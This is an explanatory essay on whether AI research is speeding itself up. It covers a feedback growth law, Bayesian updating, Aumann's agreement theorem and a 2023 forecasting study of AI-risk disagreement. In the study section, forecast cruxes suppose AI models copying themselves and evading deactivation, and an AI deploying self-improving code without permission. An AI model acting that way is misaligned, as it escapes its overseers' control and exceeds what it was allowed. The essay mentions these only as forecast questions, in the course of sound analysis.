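# Why rational observers can keep disagreeing about whether AI research is speeding itself up

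## What the two camps dispute, and how evidence changes a belief

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems can help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, and for decades it was mainly a subject for theorists. By late 2026, people were using figures to argue about it. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) lists it alongside the AI bubble and job losses. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But much of the unpublished evidence can be interpreted in several ways, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some informed people think such figures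 show that AI research has begun to speed itself up, while others who are just as informed attribute them to good tools and a great deal of money.

The two camps disagree about the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster because better AI does more of the research, even with computing power fixed. The acceleration camp gives this a high probability, and the gradual camp gives it a low one. The labels refer only to this question. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues the gradual case but still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

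### Three claims under one name

People who argue about this often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The *tool claim* is that AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The *pace claim* is that AI progress as a whole is now faster as a result. The *feedback claim* is that the effect is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Few people close to the work dispute the tool claim. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) for every workday of human labour, and each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since counting began in January 2025. Yet OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these counts. One reason is that speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole by less. Suppose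 coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it four times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's speed. Faster coding also doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a week on a thousand chips.

The pace claim is also a claim about what is causing the acceleration. Laboratories have been buying chips and hiring people throughout, and either could explain why progress sped up. OpenAI itself notes that its computing power grew significantly over the period in which its experiments multiplied.

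A real gain in pace caused by AI doesn't establish the feedback claim. If AI tools raise progress from one unit a year to two, and it then stays at two, the tool claim and the pace claim are true but the feedback claim is false. Lambert's position is close to this. He thinks that models have become central to their own development, but that friction reduces the gains because agents working in parallel repeat each other's work, research still depends on the scarce intuition of a few people, and someone has to decide who gets the chips. He expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

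People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of these claims, which makes it hard to tell who disagrees with whom. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in his laboratory's progress, and the article explains it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models. This combines the tool claim with some of the pace claim. Lambert reserves the phrase for a closed loop in which each model yields a bigger improvement than the last, which amounts to the feedback claim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) ties the term to AI that writes code without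 human supervision.

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected the terms used in more than two dozen publications since Good's and found that most authors coin a term that nobody uses again. One pair that deserves wider use comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. Terms are no more consistent in the research literature. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and complain that researchers use the same vocabulary for quite different ambitions.

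So part of the dispute is about words, and Kavukcuoglu and Lambert could both be right. In a note for METR, two economists say they stopped using the phrase as a technical term for this reason and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

Full autonomy does not settle that question, although many people treat it as the decisive threshold. Good thought that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the one before. Whether it follows depends on how two quantities compare.

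### The growth law

Write S for the quality of AI software. A convenient measure is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level: if S doubles, half the computing power will do. Write R for research effort, meaning the people, experiments and AI labour that go into better software. A growth law that economists have long used for innovation in general, and that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, is then

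growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or queue for the same machines. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast the work gets harder. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises to make up for it.

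With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, growth slows. For growth to stay steady, R must rise just fast enough for R^λ to offset S^(−β), in which case S grows in proportion to R^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is the feedback strength, r, which is the number of doublings of software quality that one doubling of research effort produces in the long run.

Now let AI do the research. Better software means that the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones, so suppose that R is proportional to S. Putting S in the place of R gives

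growth rate of S = constant · S^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on S alone, and it rises with S exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. If the first doubling of software quality then takes 12 months, the next takes 10.4 and the one after that 9.1. If the two exponents are swapped, r is about 0.67 and the three doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months. AI does all of the research in both cases. When r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

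Ideas get harder to find in the accelerating case too, since β is 0.4 there, but effort grows faster than difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that progress can speed up over calendar time while each improvement takes more work. So if someone in the gradual camp shows that AI research is getting harder, they have shown that β is positive, but r may still be above 1.

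The exponents can also change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels now run at 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. A loop that depends on such gains produces a burst of progress and then stalls.

### Where the loop stands now

Until AI does the research, the condition r > 1 does not settle whether AI research is speeding itself up. While people still do much of the work, a better model raises research effort by less than the simple law assumes. Observers therefore have to measure the increase, which requires a scale for how good a model is.

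A capabilities index supplies one. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score, because any single benchmark soon stops being informative as the best models all score near 100%. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that even models with few tests in common can be compared on one scale. The points have no natural meaning, but they can be related to training computing power, because each tripling of that power adds a roughly constant number of points, about seven by the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. An upward bend in the index over time may therefore reflect only faster purchases of chips.

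They use the ECI to roughly estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Software efficiency has about tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips for experiments, which makes r about 1. On that basis, the feedback sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, over a period when the company's models rose by 16 points. Spread evenly, the gain is about 9% per point, a little over half of the required 15%.

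This is the most direct attempt to test the feedback claim with public numbers, and the result favours the gradual camp. The tool claim holds and the loop exists, but the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. The authors say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the return was probably rising, so the latest value may be higher, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The value of r is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing one rough estimate of a tripling by another, and it falls exactly on the dividing line. One of the estimates they list is tenfold yearly progress in software. Using that estimate and changing nothing else gives an r near 2 and a threshold near 7%, which is below 9%, so changing one input reverses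 the result.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

When the numbers are this loose, people fall back on what they believed before they saw them. Probability theory has an exact account of how the two combine. An observer's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before some piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The rule that links them, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is simplest in odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Then

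posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

Alma and Gregor are imaginary observers. Alma, of the acceleration camp, starts at 50% for the feedback claim, and Gregor, of the gradual camp, starts at 1%. A laboratory then reports that its software improved faster in the second half of the year than in the first, although its computing power stayed flat. Both observers judge that such a report has a 60% chance of appearing if the feedback claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, since something else, such as a lucky idea, could cause the faster improvement. The likelihood ratio is 3, so each observer's odds triple. Alma's odds rise from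 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and Gregor's rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%.

Both observers saw the same report, agreed completely on how strong its evidence was, and correctly multiplied their odds by three. Yet the gap between their probabilities grew from 49 to 72 percentage points.

The rule also explains why one side's striking figures often fail to persuade the other. By Anthropic's own count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is strong evidence for the tool claim, but someone who accepts that coding agents work and denies the feedback claim would also have expected a large increase. The figure is nearly as probable if the feedback claim is false as if it is true, so its likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1, and neither Alma nor Gregor should become much more confident or doubtful about it.

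### Two senses of "rational"

In one sense, Alma and Gregor are both clearly rational. Each holds probabilities that are consistent with one another and updates them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. This is *coherent updating*, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who developed the subjective theory of probability in the twentieth century, thought that logic could require little more. Bayes' rule doesn't require a starting probability of 50% or 1%. Gregor could have started at one in a billion and been just as coherent.

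Most people expect more of a rational observer than correct updating. Someone who starts out nearly certain that the Moon is hollow can update correctly for years and still strike everyone else as unreasonable. The more demanding sense of "rational" therefore also requires a reasonable starting point, a prior that fits what the observer already knows. Gregor might defend his prior by pointing to other industries, where steady progress has long required more and more researchers. Alma might defend hers by pointing out that no earlier technology could do research. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which of them is weighing this background knowledge correctly.

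It doesn't supply the 60% and the 20% either. Those figures came from the observers' own assumptions about how laboratories behave with and without strong feedback, which the two happened to share. Two coherent people can differ over those assumptions as easily as over the prior, and the same report may then move their beliefs in opposite directions.

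## When people with the same starting beliefs must agree

Suppose instead that Alma and Gregor had started from the same prior and differed only in what they had read and heard since. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Alma and Gregor would therefore have to agree once their posteriors were common knowledge, however different their information, and neither would have to reveal any evidence.

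Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. An announcement becomes common knowledge if they see each other in the room when someone makes it. If each looks up the other's forecast in private, both know the two forecasts, but the forecasts are not common knowledge.

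### Why the numbers must match

Aumann gave a four-state example to show that the endless chain matters. In a version adapted to AI, a laboratory is in one of four situations, W, X, Y or Z, which Alma and Gregor both consider equally likely at the start. The feedback claim is true in W and Z. Alma's contact tells her whether the situation is one of W and X or one of Y and Z. Gregor's contact tells him only whether it is Z. Each knows what the other's contact can reveal. The information each person receives divides the situations into groups that the person can tell apart, but does not distinguish the situations inside a group. Theorists call this division an *information partition*.

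| | Groups the person can tell apart | Probability of the claim in each |
|---|---|---|
| Alma | {W, X} and {Y, Z} | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Gregor | {W, X, Y} and {Z} | 1/3 and 1 |

The true situation is W, so Alma's probability is 1/2 and Gregor's is 1/3. They differ even though each can work out the other's probability. Alma knows that the situation is W or X, and Gregor's probability would be 1/3 in both. Gregor knows that Alma's probability is 1/2 whatever she heard. But he can't rule out Y, where Alma wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. He therefore doesn't know that she knows his probability, so their probabilities aren't common knowledge.

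The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, average to the prior. Gregor's posterior is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which averages to 1/2, the prior he shares with Alma. For his posterior to be common knowledge, it would have to be the same in every situation that the chain of "he thinks that she may think" can reach, and here the chain reaches all four. It would then have to equal its average, 1/2, which is also Alma's posterior. The general proof applies the same argument to whatever set of situations the chain reaches. If both people's posteriors are common knowledge, each must equal the prior probability of the event given that set, so two people with the same prior must have the same posterior.

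### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Common knowledge of probabilities is a strong assumption, but people can reach it by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people who keep announcing their current probabilities end up with equal ones (described in Liang 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*). If there are finitely many possibilities, they reach agreement in fewer steps than the total number of groups in their two partitions.

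Gregor starts by announcing 1/3. If Alma's contact had told her "Y or Z", his announcement would have ruled out Z for her, and she would have dropped to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2. Gregor can then infer that the situation is W or X, even though Alma never told him what her contact said, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The estimate they agree on can be poor. In a case that Liang describes, two people each know one of two facts, and a claim is true exactly when the facts match. Both give the claim a probability of 1/2, and announcing their estimates never changes that, although they could settle the matter by telling each other the facts. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, describe two scientists who both start at 75% for a proposition that is false. After different experiments, one is at 86% and the other at 71%. They exchange estimates for several rounds and, without making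 any mistakes, agree on 78%, which is further from the truth than where they started.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that such conversations need not be impractically long. On the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For a gap of ten percentage points and a probability of 90%, that is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or about a thousand messages, up to a constant factor. Halving the permitted gap quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know, and each message can be as short as two bits.

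The calculations needed to reach agreement are harder than the conversation. Aaronson also gave a procedure for people with limited computing ability, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion at the same tolerances. He concedes that this isn't practical. Still, his results make it difficult to blame persistent disagreement on a shortage of conversation, because a thousand messages isn't many for a profession that regularly argues online.

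He also points out a testable consequence. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be higher or lower, but she can't predict which. Cowen and Hanson (2004) observe in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people in real disputes reliably predict the direction in which their opponents will differ from them. Anyone who follows the argument over AI acceleration could do the same for a dozen well-known participants, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must not hold for them.

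### Which premises observers of AI meet

Doubts about honest reporting can explain a large disagreement only if the observers strongly distrust each other. They may have some reason to. Laboratory staff may own shares in their employers, and a commentator who has spent three years calling the boom a bubble would be embarrassed to move to 30%. But Cowen and Hanson note that a listener's estimate is a weighted average of what they would believe if the report were sound and what they would believe if it were not. If Alma and Gregor each see only a 5% chance that the other is lying or has misunderstood, their estimates can stay slightly different, but one can't stay at 50% while the other stays at 1%.

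Common knowledge of each other's probabilities fails more often, because most people in this argument never publish a probability for the feedback claim. They describe it in words or give a number for something else. When Kavukcuoglu and Lambert use "recursive self-improvement" for different things, they aren't giving probabilities for the same event, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. People can fix this by defining the claim, stating their numbers and answering one another in public, as forecasters on opposite sides of the AI-risk question have done for weeks at a time.

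Aumann's theorem covers people with different information, so the fact that laboratories see training runs that outsiders don't is not enough to explain lasting disagreement. In one of his examples, two people privately toss the same coin, whose bias is unknown. One gets three heads in four tosses and the other gets one head in four, so they announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next toss. Neither knows how many tosses the other made, and a single toss each could have produced the same numbers, so each may lean towards their own evidence at first. But if they keep announcing revised estimates, and share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to get, their estimates must end up equal.

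Similarly, an outsider who hears a laboratory researcher say "70%" has to weigh whether the number comes from an unreleased experiment or from a chart that everybody has seen. Secrecy interferes before that point, when the researcher may not give a candid number or outsiders can't tell it from marketing. The researcher's estimate then never becomes common knowledge, which the theorem requires, so continued disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem. Secrecy also can't fully explain the disagreement, because outsiders who rely on the same public figures disagree with one another too.

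The premise that people process information in the same way is easier to miss, because Aumann's statement of the theorem leaves part of it out. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that the proof requires two people to share a prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge that they do both. If Gregor thinks that Alma may have been too impressed by a good demonstration, he will discount her probability, even if she has weighed everything perfectly. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly and commonly know each other's probabilities, but still differ because they lack common knowledge that they all reason this way. This fits the AI dispute well, since each camp already has an explanation for how the other goes wrong.

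Bayes' rule can't settle what to believe without a likelihood ratio, and for many statements nobody has a credible one. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) models a person who hears something like "scenario A is at least twice as likely as scenario B" and knows nothing about how the statement came about. The person adopts the belief closest to their prior that fits the statement. Several measures of closeness reproduce Bayes' rule in ordinary cases but can give different answers for a statement of this kind, so two people with the same prior and the same information may end up with different beliefs. In the basic model, listeners take the statement as true, so it describes a trusting reader of a laboratory's announcements better than one who asks why the laboratory chose to publish them.

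### Must rational people share a prior?

Economists have argued for decades about the remaining premise, the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann adopted this view, though he admitted in 1976 that his theorem might count against it, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". He answered that such people may suspect each other of systematic errors.

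Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argued that people with common priors could never disagree in public, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. He also asked why economists let tastes differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory derives both from each person's choices. Lederman's cases weaken the first argument, because they allow public disagreement among people who share a prior. The question about tastes is harder to answer. A common reply is that economists could explain anything if they were free to choose everyone's priors, but Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that they already have that freedom with tastes. Allowing different priors also leaves many constraints in place. For example, Alma's and Gregor's odds both still had to triple.

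Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguished two readings of a prior. On the first, it is what people believed at some actual earlier time, before their information diverged. Bayesian theory doesn't require those earlier beliefs to be equal. On the second, there was no earlier time, and the prior is only a convenient way of writing down what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. It is then unclear what it means to call such priors "common".

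Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage could be hypothetical. He proved that if people with the same information always assign the same probabilities, and update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin fairly objects that the first condition just restates the common prior assumption. Gul's question is also awkward for the AI case, because Alma and Gregor probably never held identical views about self-sustaining acceleration before reading different things.

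### Where a prior comes from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks whether a person's prior fits their own beliefs about how they came to have it, rather than whether two people's priors must match. He imagines a standpoint from which Alma doesn't yet know which priors she and Gregor will receive. Her beliefs at that standpoint are her *pre-prior*. Hanson's condition, pre-rationality, is that her actual prior should be what she gets by updating her pre-prior on who received which prior.

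Alma's pre-prior must therefore put the feedback claim at 50% given that she received 50% and Gregor received 1%, and at 1% given that the two were switched. Suppose she thinks that chance assigned the priors, and could as easily have switched them whether or not the claim is true. Then who received which prior is no evidence about AI, and the two probabilities must be equal, but they aren't. So she must either give up her prior or believe that whatever gave her 50% depended on the facts about AI, while whatever gave Gregor 1% did not.

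Ordinary accounts of where outlooks come from make it hard to believe that one person's is more likely to be accurate than another's. If genes influence optimism, a sister and brother inherit theirs from the same parents by the same rules, and what they inherit doesn't depend on how hard it is to improve AI software. Hanson thinks the same is true of culture, since there is little reason to suppose that some children are better than others at picking out the most accurate attitudes around them.

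Alma and Gregor can both examine the reasons they gave for their priors, so talking should remove any disagreement that exists because one of them hadn't thought of the other's point. Hanson's argument applies to the disagreement that remains. Perhaps Gregor trained as an economist, and Alma trained in a machine-learning group during years when every larger model worked better. They can share any facts their training taught them, but where it gave them only a habit of expecting little or much from technology, each needs some reason to trust that habit over the other's.

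*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on Hanson's paper, calls the argument "not clearly right". One obvious objection to the imagined standpoint is that nobody has ever held beliefs before having a prior. If Alma had to drop every belief with an accidental origin, she would also lose the beliefs about genes and upbringing that revealed the accident. Hanson can answer that he requires only that her prior be consistent with her own account of its origins, which seems reasonable. But consistency doesn't determine the right number, so Alma could accept the whole argument and still not know whether her probability should be 50%, 1% or something else.

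### Learning that equally informed people disagree

After the laboratory's report, Alma was at 75% and Gregor at 3%. Suppose she now learns his number, and knows that he has read everything she has and is as careful as she is. If she sides with Gul and Morris, she may say that he has a different prior, so she learns nothing new about AI from his 3%. That position is coherent, but it requires her to be sure that the prior explains the whole gap, and she rarely can be. Gregor may have noticed a benchmark flaw that she missed, or she may have made a mistake. She therefore has some reason to move toward his number, whichever side she takes in the debate over priors.

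Cowen and Hanson give the example of two witnesses who glimpse a speeding car. One thinks it was an old tan Ford and the other a newer brown Chevy. If one witness has better eyesight, both should give that witness's report more weight, but neither should favor an impression just because it is their own. Accepting this principle doesn't determine exactly what probability two people should agree on. Alma and Gregor would arrive at 39% by averaging their probabilities, but at 23% by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

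Alma could reasonably stay near 75% if she had a specific reason to think herself the better judge of this question. Most people find such reasons too easily. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They tentatively conclude that most disagreements come from people favouring their own judgement in a way they would criticise in anyone else.

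Counting how many people hold each view helps only if those people reached it separately. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2018) describes a "royal family" of five people who all watch one another, while a public of any size watches them. If each person starts with weak evidence, all five may begin with the wrong answer, and the whole public then follows them. The chance of this doesn't shrink as the public grows. But in networks where everyone who is watched also watches back, large groups almost always reach the truth, under mild conditions on what people know at the start. In the argument over AI acceleration, a few laboratory leaders and a few prominent sceptics resemble royal families, because everybody reads them and they can't read everybody in return.

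## What forecasters did when they shared evidence on AI risk

Twenty-two people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 debating it. They put probabilities on a defined event, gave their reasons and answered objections. This brought them closer to the conditions of Aumann's theorem than most people who argue about AI, but their estimates hardly converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study in detail, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

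The forecasts were about an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is a different question from whether acceleration will sustain itself. One person can expect AI research to speed itself up and still trust people to control the result, while another expects slow progress to end in disaster. The study's "concerned" and "sceptical" groups therefore don't correspond to the acceleration and gradual camps. The study is still relevant to the dispute over acceleration because it records how informed opponents responded to each other's evidence.

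### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, had run a larger tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed the format, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

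The 2023 study used fewer people and gave them more time. The organisers picked 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. They then recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

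The median sceptic took part for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Little of even this small movement came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4, a response that happened outside the study. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one more corrected a typing error.

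### Scoring the questions that might change minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe given a "yes". The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe given a "no" from those two numbers and the person's original estimate.

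Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. *Value of information* measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux, then

value of information = P(C) · D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)). D measures how far the new probability q is from the old one p. It is zero if they are equal, and it counts a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as more significant than its size in percentage points would suggest.

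Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of the catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that AI will have this ability would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. The value of information for this question is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. That is about 2% of the maximum, 0.217, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The maximum depends on how unsure the forecaster is at the start. It is 0.244 for someone at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, because someone that confident expects to learn very little from anything.

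*Value of discrimination* measures how much two people can expect the answer to a question to narrow their disagreement. It is negative if they can expect to disagree more afterwards. The participants found nothing like a near-perfect crux, which would be a question where two people agree that catastrophe is very likely after a "yes" and very unlikely after a "no", and disagree only about whether "yes" will happen.

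The forecasters' best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In the typical pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake put AI risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake saw a 15% chance of a positive finding and would barely change their risk estimate either way. Yael saw a 31.5% chance and would raise their risk estimate to 30.5% after a positive finding or lower it to 19.4% without one. The gap of 22.7 points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19.

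The organisers weighted the two outcomes by combining the pair's probabilities of a "yes" using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then 21.7 percentage points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the crux closes 5.35% of the disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to about 1.2 points. Most of the narrowing comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing alarming turns up. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

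The questions with the highest value of information were different for each group:

| Group | Question about the years to 2030 | Group's median probability of "yes" | Median share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Will the median superforecaster from the tournament put the risk at 5% or more? | 5% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Will top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 20% | 0.45% |
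| Sceptics | Will an AI, acting on its own, change or heavily influence a democratic election? | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Concerned | Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 2.43% |
| Concerned | Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | Will METR or a similar group find the three dangerous abilities? | 25% | 1.35% |

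Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. This may be reasonable rather than conformist, because if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But the median sceptic would not change their forecast at all in response to the safety researchers, so the question about those researchers would widen the typical gap by about 10%. Several popular talking points had no value for the typical member of either group, including whether US growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

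Two of the cruxes were closely related to self-sustaining acceleration. The first was whether an AI would, without being asked, write AI software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. The concerned group put the probability at 10% and the sceptics at 2%. The second was whether the computing power needed for a leading result in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Participants tended to see such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself, and the question was among the best for narrowing the gap between the two groups.

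The groups' odds on the first of these differed by a factor of about five, compared with 330 for catastrophe. If the event happened, the groups' median estimates of catastrophe would be 30% and 0.21%. These were ten-minute forecasts about an unusually specific event, but they suggest that agreeing on whether AI can improve itself would resolve almost none of the disagreement about catastrophe.

### Where the groups agreed

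Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

The two groups also gave fairly similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make average well-being very low, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed about when this would happen. The concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100 and only 4% on the nine centuries after that. The sceptics put 7.6% on the years before 2100, 12% on the next century and 20% on the rest of the period.

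The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would rapidly speed up further AI progress. Sceptics replied that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society would be slow to adopt what laboratories built. They also gave a 20% chance that very capable AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

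### Why they still disagreed

Ignorance, the simplest explanation for the disagreement, doesn't fit these sceptics. They put in more hours than their opponents and could state the concerned group's main arguments about as well as the concerned group could. Ignorance may still explain lower concern among experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least worried, although worried people also have more reason to read about safety.

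Definitions explain part of the gap. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, separates disagreements over definitions from those over facts, causes and morals. The organisers of the forecasting study fixed its central definition in advance, but their choice still affected the numbers. When they asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 47 on this question, compared with about 330 for existential catastrophe. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, so a definition that required near-extinction made them look less worried about AI than they were.

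The participants also interpreted the same events differently. Ten thought that world economic growth of more than 15% in any year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups were split on this, so the disagreement was not simply a result of which side people were on. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to produce this growth would be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it. Similarly, some concerned participants said that a positive finding from METR would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

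Different priors probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that forecasts with many steps usually fail, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival alongside smarter machines was the extraordinary claim. Eight weeks of discussion produced many arguments but little new evidence about the future, so under Bayes' rule even perfectly rational people would have changed their forecasts little.

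Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to judge the concerned group's longer chains of reasoning. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, so the longer reasoning may come from the position rather than the people who hold it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument is too weak.

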